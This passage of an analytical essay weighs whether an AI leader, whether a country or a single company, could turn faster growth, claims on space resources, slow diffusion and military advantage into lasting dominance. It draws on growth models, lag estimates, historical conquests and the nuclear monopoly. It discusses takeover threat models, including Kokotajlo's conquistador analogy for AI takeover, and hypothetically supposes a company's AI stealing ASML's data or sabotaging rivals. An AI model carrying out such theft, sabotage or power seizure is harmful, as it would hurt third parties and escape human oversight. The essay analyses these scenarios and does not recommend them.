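Software is about 2 percent of the American economy, so infinitely productive software would raise output by about 2 percent if σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, were 0.5. Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, which makes the gain smaller. At that value, infinitely productive machines for all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, would raise output by less than 20 percent.

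The result is very sensitive to σ. For cognitive work, output rises by 50 percent if σ is 0.5 and more than triples if σ is 0.75. The result also assumes that people replaced by machines do no other work. Erdil and Besiroglu assume instead that all the freed workers and equipment move to the remaining tasks. With σ at 0.5 and a tenth of tasks left for humans, they find that output would rise a hundredfold. The same formula would give only a tenfold rise if nobody moved. In Jones and Tonetti's example of cognitive work, full movement would raise the gain from less than 20 percent to almost 80 percent. The actual gain is probably somewhere in between, since an accountant can't become an electrician overnight, though AI instruction might shorten the training.

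Those calculations cover a single change, but Jones and Tonetti also simulate a feedback loop in which automation produces new ideas and the new ideas produce more automation. In one version, machines keep improving relative to people at the rate they have across American business since 1950. Growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would have been at a constant growth rate. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. If 3 percent of tasks can never be automated, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is half a percent a year.

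The fast version is surprisingly close to Davidson's curve. Both are examples of growth that follows

dX/dt = gX^Φ

where X is output, starting at 1, g is the initial growth rate, and Φ (phi) measures how strongly growth feeds on itself. Above 1, output becomes infinite after 1/((Φ − 1)g) years. Davidson's formula is the case where Φ equals 2. Jones and Tonetti's fast version has a Φ of 2.06, while their slow version has 0.95, just short of the level at which growth explodes. So they don't disagree with Davidson about what is mathematically possible. They disagree about how fast machines will improve at the tasks people still do, and whether any of those tasks will be left at the end.

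Their evidence on this is weaker than the precision of the simulations suggests. To estimate how many tasks machines had taken over since 1950, they asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and guess when each had been automated, a step they call "heroic". If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum gap between the yearly improvement of machines and that of people falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

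Other economists expect even less. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add at most 0.66 percent to productivity over ten years, and thought the real figure would be lower because many tasks have no clear measure of success from which an AI could learn. Acemoglu first published this estimate in 2024, when AI could do far less than it can now, and it concerns the automation of some tasks, not AI that can do nearly everything. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* adds that even with such AI, the need for people to check the work might remain a bottleneck. If AI did 99 percent of the work, human oversight of the remaining 1 percent could hold back everything else. A small group might skip the checking to move faster, but its economy would then depend on trusting AI, and the same trust could undo a coup.

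People who expect explosive growth reply that the bottlenecks will soon be automated too. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes production bottlenecks. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) forecasts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, mainly because it puts automation earlier than Jones and Tonetti do.

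The best evidence for speed concerns AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports estimates of r, the growth of research labour relative to the rate at which new ideas get harder to find. If AI did all the research, progress would accelerate for as long as r stayed above 1. Estimates from three subfields of AI range from 1.2 to 1.9. At those levels, and with no other bottlenecks, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

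Faster AI research does not automatically speed up the production of houses, steel and food. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) connects the two in a model where progress in one field helps research in others and a richer economy pays for more research. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and only 5 percent of the work in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this in the model if automation advances fast enough. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) shows that if automation advances too slowly, the tasks that only humans can do take up a growing share of the cost of research, and growth slows.

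Robots may matter more to economic growth than AI researchers. Trammell and Korinek, who review the economic models, find that automating production alone would dramatically raise growth, because machines could then make more machines, while automating research alone might not. Erdil and Besiroglu roughly estimate that the computing hardware to replace one worker would cost $15,000. At that price, an economy that invested a fifth of its output could grow by more than 30 percent a year, their threshold for explosive growth, even if technology stood still. However, the estimate leaves out robot bodies. An industrial robot for a job such as spot welding costs around $100,000, and if every AI worker needed one, the same formula would require the economy to invest more than four-fifths of its output to reach 30 percent growth. Many AI workers would need no body, and mass production would make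 robots cheaper, but growth would still depend heavily on their price.

New technology would help too. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth would keep accelerating as long as doubling the number of machines and AI workers raised output by about 60 percent or more, even though ideas are getting harder to find. They consider the main objections, including regulation, scarce land and energy, slow automation and unreliable AI, and judge each unlikely to prevent explosive growth. They warn that several of these objections depend on the same σ, so they might succeed or fail together. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

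For premise 2, the timing of faster growth matters as much as its eventual rate. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth speeds up only after the vast majority of weak links are gone, so a leader might spend most of its head start waiting for the large gains. If the United States grew at 10 percent a year for five years while everyone else grew at 2 percent, its share of world output would rise from 25 percent to about 33 percent, making it much richer but leaving it well short of half. Davidson's argument requires the leader to still be ahead when the slow stage ends.

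GDP may also be a poor guide to power. When factories become more productive, their goods get cheaper, and slower-growing services such as nursing take up a larger share of spending. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that physical industry could expand enormously without GDP showing it. A country might make most of the world's steel, chips and drones while its share of world GDP rose much less, so that share would understate its military power.

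### Resources in space

If growth on Earth has a limit, the leader's dominance could be temporary, as it was in the example with 60 and 40 units. Davidson's second argument is that the leader might make it permanent by using its temporary advantage to claim most of the Sun's energy before anyone else was able to. Less than a billionth of that energy reaches the Earth, so a country that could collect the rest might multiply its output by up to a billion, provided it didn't run out of raw materials.

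If the larger economy in the example reached its limit with 98 percent of world output and took the same share of the solar system's energy, the smaller economy would still reach its own limit on Earth eight years later. But this time it would not catch up, because the resources it needed to do so would be gone.

Claiming space resources in proportion to output can preserve a lead but can't create one. A country with 60 percent of world output that took 60 percent of the solar system would be no more dominant than before. To take 90 percent or more, it would need some advantage from arriving first. Davidson thinks such an advantage is plausible but leaves the question open. Other countries would anticipate this and might use force to stop it, although the leader could try to reassure them by promising to respect their sovereignty on Earth.

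The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids countries to claim territory in space, but it has no means of enforcement against a country that all others fear. A more practical weakness of the argument is that it assumes the leader can build industry in space on a vast scale in the few years before others catch up. If the bottlenecks that economists describe substantially slow growth, rivals will have time to build their own rockets.

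### A single company

Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. It would first need a monopoly on frontier AI. It might be the first to automate AI research and get a burst of progress, then use its better software to attract investment and buy most of the world's AI chips. It could also lobby for favourable regulation or sabotage its rivals. Since AI would eventually do far more thinking than people, a company with this monopoly would control nearly all of the world's cognitive work.

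A company with a technological lead would then need factories, robots and power stations. Davidson puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion, or four years of world output. Even by spending $1 trillion a year, the company could not overtake that total through purchases alone. But if it acquired $1 trillion of capital that could copy itself every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, more than everyone else combined.

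The result depends almost entirely on how fast the capital doubles. If doubling took two months instead of one, the company would have about $23 trillion after nine months, less than 6 percent of what the rest of the world had. Davidson estimates that doubling would take about a year just after AGI, in which case the company would need almost nine years. In a later note he says that AI might be far more capable than that by the time it mattered, which would make faster doubling more plausible. Even then, doubling every month would require the company to build $256 trillion worth of plant in the ninth month, nearly two-thirds of everything the world has today, and to find the ore, electricity and land for it.

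A company would have one advantage over a country in that its managers could refuse any sale that helped a competitor catch up, whereas a country's firms compete with one another and sell to whoever pays. But a government would have strong national security reasons to stop a company whose industrial strength was about to exceed its own.

Today's AI companies are very far from this. In *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), Fortune reported from a securities filing that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, its annual revenue would be $68 billion, less than a tenth of one percent of world output, and it would need almost 15 years to take in $1 trillion, before any costs. With no operating profit to invest, the company would have to raise the money from lenders and shareholders.

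Investors might provide it, though. The same filing listed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, which is close to Davidson's first trillion. But much of that money will go to renting other companies' equipment, and data centres can't build copies of themselves. Revenue also grew by 47 percent in a single quarter. Seven more quarters at that rate would bring it to about $1 trillion a year, but growth had already slowed from 144 percent the quarter before. Raising the first trillion dollars looks easier than the rest of Davidson's scenario. No large economy has ever doubled in a year, let alone a month, and some government could tax or seize the factories of a company that tried to make one do so.

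## How fast others copy the leader

Premise 3 is that rivals don't copy the technology fast enough to close the gap. Diffusion, the spread of a technology from those who developed it to others, can happen through sale, imitation, theft or independent discovery. A leader who blocks one route may leave the others open.

Sale is usually the fastest way for a technology to spread, because the seller wants it to happen. It slows down when the leader would rather keep an advantage than earn money from it, or when a government requires licences. Buyers may also be able to use a technology without learning how to make it. For example, a German firm that rents an American AI model over the internet never receives the model's parameters.

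Imitators start from what the leader sells or publishes. In 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, with a graph showing that it did better the longer it worked. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. The Chinese company DeepSeek released one within months. Developers can also copy a model by distillation, which means training a new model on its answers. Knowledge that a product doesn't reveal is harder to copy. For example, an engineer who takes apart an advanced chip may still have little idea how the factory makes such chips so reliably.

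Rivals can steal secret designs, but they still have to build them. The Soviet Union tested a close copy of an American atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the original. By most estimates, spying saved it only a year or two, because it also had to find uranium and build reactors. A stolen AI model would be useful much sooner because its parameters are a large file, although the thief would need enough chips to run it.

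Others can independently discover what a leader keeps secret. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, invented an encryption method that the agency kept secret. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found the same method in 1977 and published it.

### Having a technology and using it widely

A technology can arrive in a country long before it makes much difference to the economy. American factories took about forty years to switch to electric motors. The economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri studied 25 technologies in 139 countries over about two centuries and found that new inventions now reach poor countries sooner than they used to. The internet, for example, reached them about six years after it reached rich countries. But the gap between rich and poor countries in how intensively they use new technologies has been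 growing.

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that using a technology widely matters more to the balance of power than inventing it first. He focuses on general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which improve work in many industries, whereas an older view holds that great powers rise by dominating a few new industries and collecting the profits. General-purpose technologies raise productivity gradually, often decades after their invention, and help most where they spread most widely. Ding thinks their spread depends largely on having plenty of ordinary engineers who can adapt them to different industries.

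One of Ding's cases compares Germany and the United States between 1870 and 1914. Germany led in chemicals, and its firms made most of the world's synthetic dyes. American chemists were well behind. But the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy, and Ding gives much of the credit to machine tools. American manufacturers used them to make interchangeable metal parts, first for guns and sewing machines and later for bicycles and cars. Technical colleges trained many mechanical engineers, and engineering societies agreed on standard sizes for parts such as screws, so methods could move easily between industries.

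The United States also had a larger population than Germany, a huge domestic market and plenty of coal and iron, so wide adoption can't be the whole explanation. Even so, the case gives reason to doubt that the country with the best AI model will automatically dominate. A country with slightly worse models could produce more by using them in more factories. China has the factories, although Ding has argued elsewhere that it spreads new technologies through its economy less well than its research record suggests.

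AGI might weaken Ding's argument by removing the shortage of engineers. If AI could adapt itself to a shipyard, a country would no longer need decades to train people to adapt it. The shipyard would still need new machines, and its owners and regulators would have to allow the change.

### How far behind the rivals are

Nobody can directly observe how long a rival would need to catch up, so published estimates use past data. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open-weight model's score and finds the first day a publicly available closed model, one whose parameters its owner keeps private, scored at least as high. The scores come from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

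Other groups use different tests. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks models can finish. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a test of visual reasoning based on photographs of IKEA furniture being assembled. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives estimates for cyber skills, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports estimates for the same skills from Britain's AI Security Institute.

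| Ability and date (2026) | Models compared with the best closed ones | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, December | Best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | Raschka |
| General, December | Best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo | 177 days | Raschka |
| General, January to May | Best open-weight models | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Task length, September | Best open-weight models | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
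| Visual reasoning, September | Open-weight models | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Cyber, August | Best open-weight models | 4 to 7 months | Semafor |
| Cyber, October | Best open-weight model, China's GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

The lag also changes with each release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its parameters came out on November 4 and 93 days behind by December 3, only because 29 days had passed.

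Because the best open-weight models are Chinese, these figures also give a rough idea of how far China is behind the United States. Chinese companies keep some models closed, but those haven't always been better. In April, Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150 on Epoch's index and the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 152, a difference well within the margin of error.

Other comparisons of the two countries use percentages, which are harder to interpret. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap in test scores at 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 percent in October. Later that month Artificial Analysis revised its main index, adding practical software engineering, scientific research and more unpublished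 questions. Qi Ruifeng's *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why have American large models pulled ahead again?"; 祁瑞峰, 2026) reports that Kimi fell from fourth place on the old version to twelfth on the new one, where it scored 47 against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, a gap of 28 percent.

Either the old tests overstated Kimi's ability or the new ones understate it, since Kimi itself hadn't become worse. Qi favours the first explanation, because the new tests are closer to the long, difficult work that people now want from AI. An earlier comparison across 17 tests also supports it. Open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, sometimes by accident, so the smaller estimates probably understate the gap.

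The gap may also be growing. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that it widened slightly between October 2025 and the spring. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind. Mozilla's data suggest instead that the gap is shrinking, since the length of task that open-weight models can handle was doubling every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months, although that looks optimistic given the revised index.

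All these estimates compare models that the public can use. The leading companies have better models that they haven't released, and neither they nor outside researchers have reliably estimated how many months ahead those are. If a company used a model internally for three months before selling it, a rival three months behind the public version would be six months behind the company's best model. The gap between the two companies could still be three months if the rival also had unreleased models, but it would be six if the rival published its best model as soon as it was ready.

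AI companies can also get more out of the same model than their customers can. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes forecaster Peter Wildeford's estimate that the companies use roughly 10,000 times as much computing power on a model as ordinary users do.

### What faster progress does to a lead

Unreleased models matter most if they help to build their successors. Staff from METR, an AI evaluation group, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate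 as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident the acceleration was not explained by faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to build the models.

Doubling the rate of AI progress requires researchers' output to more than double. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that better methods and more computing power both improve models. If only the methods improve faster, they have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall rate. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers' output has to rise by the square of that figure, or four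 to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about tenfold because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelvefold. Cotra doubts that any amount of hiring could have achieved this, so a rival would probably need comparable AI to match it.

Whether this widens the lead depends on when rivals speed up. Suppose a leader that is four months ahead doubles its speed for a year, with progress measured in months at the old pace.

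| What the rival does | Gap in old-pace progress after a year | Time the rival needs to close it |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at the old pace | 16 months | 16 months |
| Doubles its speed at the same time | 4 months | 2 months |
| Doubles its speed on reaching the level at which the leader did | 8 months | 4 months |

The lead gets shorter in time if everyone speeds up together. If rivals speed up only once their own AI is good enough, the lead stays at four months, but each of those months represents twice as much progress.

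Backward-looking estimates would miss some of this. If the rival stays at the old pace, its models after a year would match what the leader had eight months earlier, but it would need another sixteen months to reach the level the leader had reached by then. If that had been happening since October 2025, the measured lag would now be about nine months. Raschka's estimate of three months suggests that Chinese companies have sped up too, at least in the models they release. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. DeepSeek and others quickly learned to build these, which may be why Chinese companies sped up.

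METR's figures are consistent with a wider lead. When it included models from all developers, its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4, which could mean that other companies had sped up less than Anthropic. But METR also offered two explanations based on measurement. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' are. Results from Anthropic's data ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the method of analysis. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The company evidently thinks its rivals could still learn a good deal from it.

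### Whether the leaks would stop

Davidson expects AI technology to spread widely abroad even after AGI, because American companies would compete to sell AI to foreign manufacturers such as German robot makers. Each sale would teach foreigners something about the technology. The seller would keep the revenue, but the whole country would lose some of its lead. Preventing this spread would take a large government effort and make the United States poorer in the short run.

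Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development, disagreed in the discussion of Davidson's essay. He argued that leaking, spying and taking products apart all happen at human speed. If AI made research a hundred times faster, engineers who took six months to copy a product would finish with something fifty years out of date by the old pace of progress. He also expected leaks to stop, because once AI systems did the research, no human would need to know the important secrets and there would be nobody to bribe or recruit as a spy. He thought a company further ahead in AI would also be better at keeping hackers out.

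Davidson agreed that spying and hacking would decline, but thought technology spread mostly through selling and publishing. He also asked why AI should speed up invention more than copying, since a copier starts with extra clues. Davidson assumed that Germany would have powerful AI of its own or could rent it, whereas Kokotajlo had in mind a period when only one country had it.

The value of a lead therefore depends largely on how fast AI progress becomes. At METR's doubled pace, a six-month lead equals a year of progress at the old pace, which a determined rival could make up, but at a hundred times the old pace it equals fifty years. Davidson estimated that in a very rapid takeoff, a six-month lead might be like having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast. He conceded that Germany might then be unable to catch up by using Chinese AI. But he expected the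 rapid phase to end as improvements in software ran out. Other countries would then get AI that was about as good, and if rebuilding the world's industry took many more years, they would still have time to copy the rest. Kokotajlo thought the industrial expansion would overlap with the rapid phase and might be largely decided by the time other countries caught up.

The number of companies selling AI matters as well. If several American companies sold access to similar models, German firms could use American AI to copy American products. A single company, or a small group in control of the government, could refuse them access. Kokotajlo added that a leader with a lead of a few months might use that time to slow its rivals down, and Davidson thought this was probably his strongest argument.

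Secret knowledge can also slow the leader. For example, an AI company that wanted better chips would need ASML's expertise. Kokotajlo suggested that the company's AI could steal ASML's data, buy ASML or hire away its staff and suppliers. Davidson replied that ASML keeps much of its knowledge on offline computers and in its employees' heads, so working around this would take many months, perhaps longer than the lead lasted.

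Kokotajlo's argument is more convincing for research methods than for products. A company can keep a training method inside its own data centres, but it has to let customers use its products, which allows distillation. Using AI systems as researchers would also create a new danger for the leader, because a thief who copied the model's parameters would get the entire research staff at once. Research done entirely by AI is still some way off, and for now the leading companies employ thousands of people who could take valuable knowledge to another employer.

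### Countries far from the frontier

Most countries have no frontier AI companies and would mainly adopt what others make. In 2026 the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving published a model of how these countries might fare if AI greatly accelerated growth in rich countries and China. It starts from the experience of Mali, which did eventually benefit from the industrial revolution, but so slowly that its income per person went from about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 to about a twenty-fifth today.

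The model treats an economy as a collection of tasks, some done by machines and some by people:

Y = (K / f)^f × (L / (1 − f))^(1 − f)

where Y is output, K is the stock of machines, L is labour and f is the share of tasks that machines do. As f rises, growth speeds up. In the central scenario the leading economies take 15 years to automate fully and end up growing at 18 percent a year. Poor countries follow the same path ten years later.

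The delay comes mostly from costs. If a robot costs $50,000 a year to run, replacing a worker who earns $65,000 in Seattle saves $15,000, while replacing one who earns $2,000 in Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, loses $48,000. Poor countries also pay more to borrow and often have unreliable electricity. The model turns these disadvantages into years:

D = h × log₂(c)

where D is the delay, h is the time it takes for the cost of machines to halve, and c is how many times worse the ratio of machine costs to wages is than in the leading economies. With a tenfold disadvantage and costs that halve every three years, the delay is about ten years.

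After 25 years, average incomes in low- and middle-income countries outside China would be about a fifth of what they would have been with no delay. Shortening the delay by one year would be worth $42.6 trillion in today's terms to the 5.4 billion people in those countries. That is nearly $8,000 per person, almost twice their current average annual income of $4,200.

These figures depend on assumptions that many economists would reject, above all that robots will take over most physical work. If robots didn't, poor countries could specialise in that work and do much better. Some poor countries would also benefit from selling minerals to the countries that build the machines. But the model may be too optimistic in assuming that poor countries eventually complete the same path. Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft, pointed out that many countries never fully caught up with earlier industrial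 revolutions. Those that did often began by selling goods made with cheap labour, and AI might close off that route by automating the work.

Premise 3 could therefore be true of some countries and false of others. A leader might stay at most a few months ahead of its closest rival but be a decade ahead of most of the world in using the technology. Dozens of governments would then depend on the leader or its rival for machines they could neither build nor easily afford, even though the leader had not outgrown everyone else.

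## From a technological lead to military dominance

According to premise 4, a technological lead gives its holder military dominance. Dominance could mean the ability to win battles, to disarm a rival so completely that it can't strike back, or to rule a population, which requires people to pay taxes and obey orders year after year. A country can have the first ability without the other two. In the 2026 war with Iran, American forces used AI to help choose targets and, by the Pentagon's count, hit more than 2,000 of them in four days. Iran still closed the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for the world's oil, mostly with threats and a few drones and mines. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson suspects that press reports exaggerated AI's part in the strikes, and notes that AI seemed to offer no good answer to the closure.

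How much military dominance a technological leader needs depends on what it wants. If it only wants to grow rich, it needs just enough force to keep others from interfering. To change a nuclear-armed rival's institutions by force, however, it would have to disarm the rival and then find people to run the country.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque

In 1519 Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, intending to conquer the Aztec Empire, which had several million people. He took the emperor hostage in the capital, Tenochtitlan, but its inhabitants rebelled in 1520 and he escaped with heavy losses. The next year he returned with about 1,000 Spaniards and an estimated 80,000 to 200,000 local allies, and captured the city. Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, seized its emperor at their first meeting,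 and ruled through him and later through puppet emperors. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, captured important ports around the Indian Ocean between 1507 and 1515, including Goa, Malacca and Hormuz.

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world with technology and diplomacy only somewhat better than its opponents'. The Spaniards' guns were very slow to reload, and many of them swapped their metal armour for more comfortable Aztec cloth armour that was almost as good. Afonso's enemies had more cannons than he did in several battles. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training could have taken Mexico, so he thinks something besides technology must have mattered, and he guesses that it was experience. The Spanish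 and Portuguese had been conquering islands and ports for decades, and Pizarro could copy Cortés, whereas the Aztecs and Incas had never dealt with invaders from overseas.

Historians increasingly study the indigenous soldiers who fought alongside the Spaniards, who made up only about 1 percent of the force that took Tenochtitlan. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024) reviews eight books on the conquests, most of which give indigenous people a leading part. One of the writers, Stefan Rinke, describes the fall of Tenochtitlan as the culmination of a larger war among Mesoamerican peoples, in which groups such as the Tlaxcalans used the Spaniards for their own ends. Another, Matthew Restall, now regrets the phrase "native allies", because many local leaders recruited the Spaniards, not the other way round.

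Disease also helped the Spaniards. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in 1520 and killed the emperor who had driven them out. A few years before Pizarro arrived, an epidemic probably killed the Inca emperor, whose sons then fought a civil war over the succession. Kokotajlo at first accepted this objection and limited his claim to times of chaos, but he withdrew the limit after reading three long histories. His best evidence is Afonso, who succeeded without the help of a plague or a civil war. But Afonso wanted only ports, and he failed to take Aden in 1513, which left the Red Sea trade open to his rivals.

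The alliances fit Kokotajlo's explanation of how conquest works, though they undermine the popular story that a few hundred men defeated an empire. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk from the same year, he describes military takeover as a diplomatic process of convincing people to obey. People tend to obey whoever they expect others to obey, so a newcomer who beats one rival looks like a safer choice to the next group, and each victory brings allies for the next battle. A commenter compared this to an epidemic. Once an advantage is large enough for conquest to spread, its reach may depend more on how many people there are to conquer than on the size of the advantage.

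People persuaded to obey can change their minds. The Kaqchikels of Guatemala fought beside the Spaniards against their neighbours and later rebelled against them. Inca resistance lasted until 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived. Another commenter pointed out that the Spaniards, who at first didn't speak the local languages, left native rulers, tribute and forced labour largely in place. They ruled the empire long before they could change how most people lived. A similar delay would matter to premise 5, which is about spreading institutions, not just collecting tribute.

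### Steamships, quinine and machine guns

European armies had a much larger technological lead in the nineteenth century. The historian Daniel Headrick writes in *The Tools of Empire* (1981) that Europeans controlled 35 percent of the world's land in 1800 and 84 percent in 1914, counting former colonies such as the United States. Their share of Africa's land rose from about a tenth in the 1870s to about nine-tenths by 1914.

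Steamships could tow warships and carry guns up rivers. In 1842 they helped a British fleet travel up the Yangtze and block the Grand Canal, which supplied Beijing with grain, and China soon accepted Britain's terms. Quinine, a drug made from tree bark, protected Europeans from malaria. A British expedition up the Niger in 1841 lost about a third of its European members, mostly to fever, but an 1854 expedition whose members took quinine daily lost none. Machine guns, modern rifles and artillery made some battles extremely one-sided. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army killed about 11,000 men and lost about 50.

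Ethiopia defeated an Italian invasion at Adwa in 1896, even though Italy was ahead in making weapons. Emperor Menelik II had acquired modern rifles and artillery from Europe, some of them from Italy itself, and he brought about 100,000 men against fewer than 20,000. Italy's lead gave it little advantage because Ethiopia could buy modern weapons abroad.

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that military leads last longest when adopting the innovation behind them takes both a lot of money and a lot of organisational change. Rifles were fairly cheap, and an existing army could use them. Aircraft carriers were expensive and required navies to retrain their crews and promote pilots over battleship officers. Britain completed the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but the United States and Japan made better use of the idea,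 and most navies never tried to adopt it. Nuclear weapons cost a great deal but required much less reorganisation, so a rich enough state could add them to its existing forces.

AI models are cheap to copy but expensive to run at scale, and an army might have to change a great deal to make full use of them. Under Horowitz's theory, a country could lead in models and still fall behind in using them to fight. A Financial Times report quoted by Ferguson suggests that perhaps 50,000 people in the United States use Maven, the Pentagon's main AI system for analysing battlefield data. The American military has about three million personnel, so even the United States, the current leader, is at an early stage of adoption.

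Nineteenth-century conquerors also had to govern the people they had defeated. In 1900 India had almost 300 million inhabitants but only about a thousand senior civil servants, most of them British, and two-thirds of its army was Indian. British rule depended on Indian soldiers, clerks and princes, and it became very hard to sustain when enough Indians stopped cooperating. AI could remove this need for local cooperation, for a conqueror as for a ruler at home, but no army yet has machines that can police, tax and administer a country. The United States had far better technology than the communist forces in Vietnam and the Taliban in Afghanistan, but it failed to impose the government it wanted in either country.

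### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States had few atomic bombs for most of its nuclear monopoly, which ended with the Soviet test of August 1949. In *The Origins of Overkill* (1983), the historian David Alan Rosenberg puts the stockpile at 2 bombs at the end of 1945, 9 in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. The military stored them in pieces, and a team of 39 people needed more than two days to assemble one. Only about 30 bombers could carry them.

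In May 1949 a committee of American officers assessed a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill as many as 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. It did not expect the attack to make the Soviet Union surrender or stop the Red Army from advancing into western Europe. The American monopoly on atomic weapons also had not prevented Moscow from blockading West Berlin in 1948 or installing communist governments across eastern Europe.

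Some Americans wanted to use their country's nuclear lead to stop others from catching up. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in 1946 that if the United States were realistic, it would not let any country except a firm ally possess atomic weapons, and would destroy a foreign project before it became a threat. His proposal was narrower than Bertrand Russell's idea of a preventive strike on the Soviet Union, because it targeted only the weapons programme. But American intelligence didn't know at the time where all the Soviet facilities were, and the Red Army could have responded to an attack by occupying much of western Europe.

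In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment attributed American restraint during the nuclear monopoly partly to ethics and partly to politics, since leaders doubted that the public would tolerate an unprovoked nuclear attack and didn't want to look like aggressors. The small stockpile suggests a simpler explanation for the first three years, that the United States couldn't have won quickly.

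The early 1950s are better evidence of American restraint than the years of the US nuclear monopoly. By 1953 the United States had more than 1,000 nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union had about 120 and few means of delivering them to American cities. President Eisenhower considered preventive war and rejected it. The United States was probably closer to being able to disarm the Soviet Union after losing its monopoly than during it, because building the weapons took longer than the monopoly lasted. A leader in AI could have the same problem if it had its best designs years before it had the factories to build them.

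### Whether AI could defeat a second strike

Nuclear powers have since built forces designed to survive an attack. Second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack, is the main obstacle to any country that hopes to dominate a nuclear power. Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe three ways to overcome it. An attacker could destroy all the defender's nuclear weapons at once, disable the networks through which its leaders order a launch, or intercept the missiles that survive.

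Computers made it easier to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons well before the recent progress in AI. Lieber and Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that accurate missiles and better sensors were making it harder for states to protect and hide their weapons. Their Belfer Center summary of the article, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, puts the chance that a warhead from an American submarine would destroy a hardened missile silo at about 9 percent in 1985 and about 90 percent today. At those rates, an attack on 200 silos with one warhead each would have left about 182 intact in 1985 and would leave about 20 now. A second warhead for each silo would leave about 2, if every warhead's chance of success were independent.

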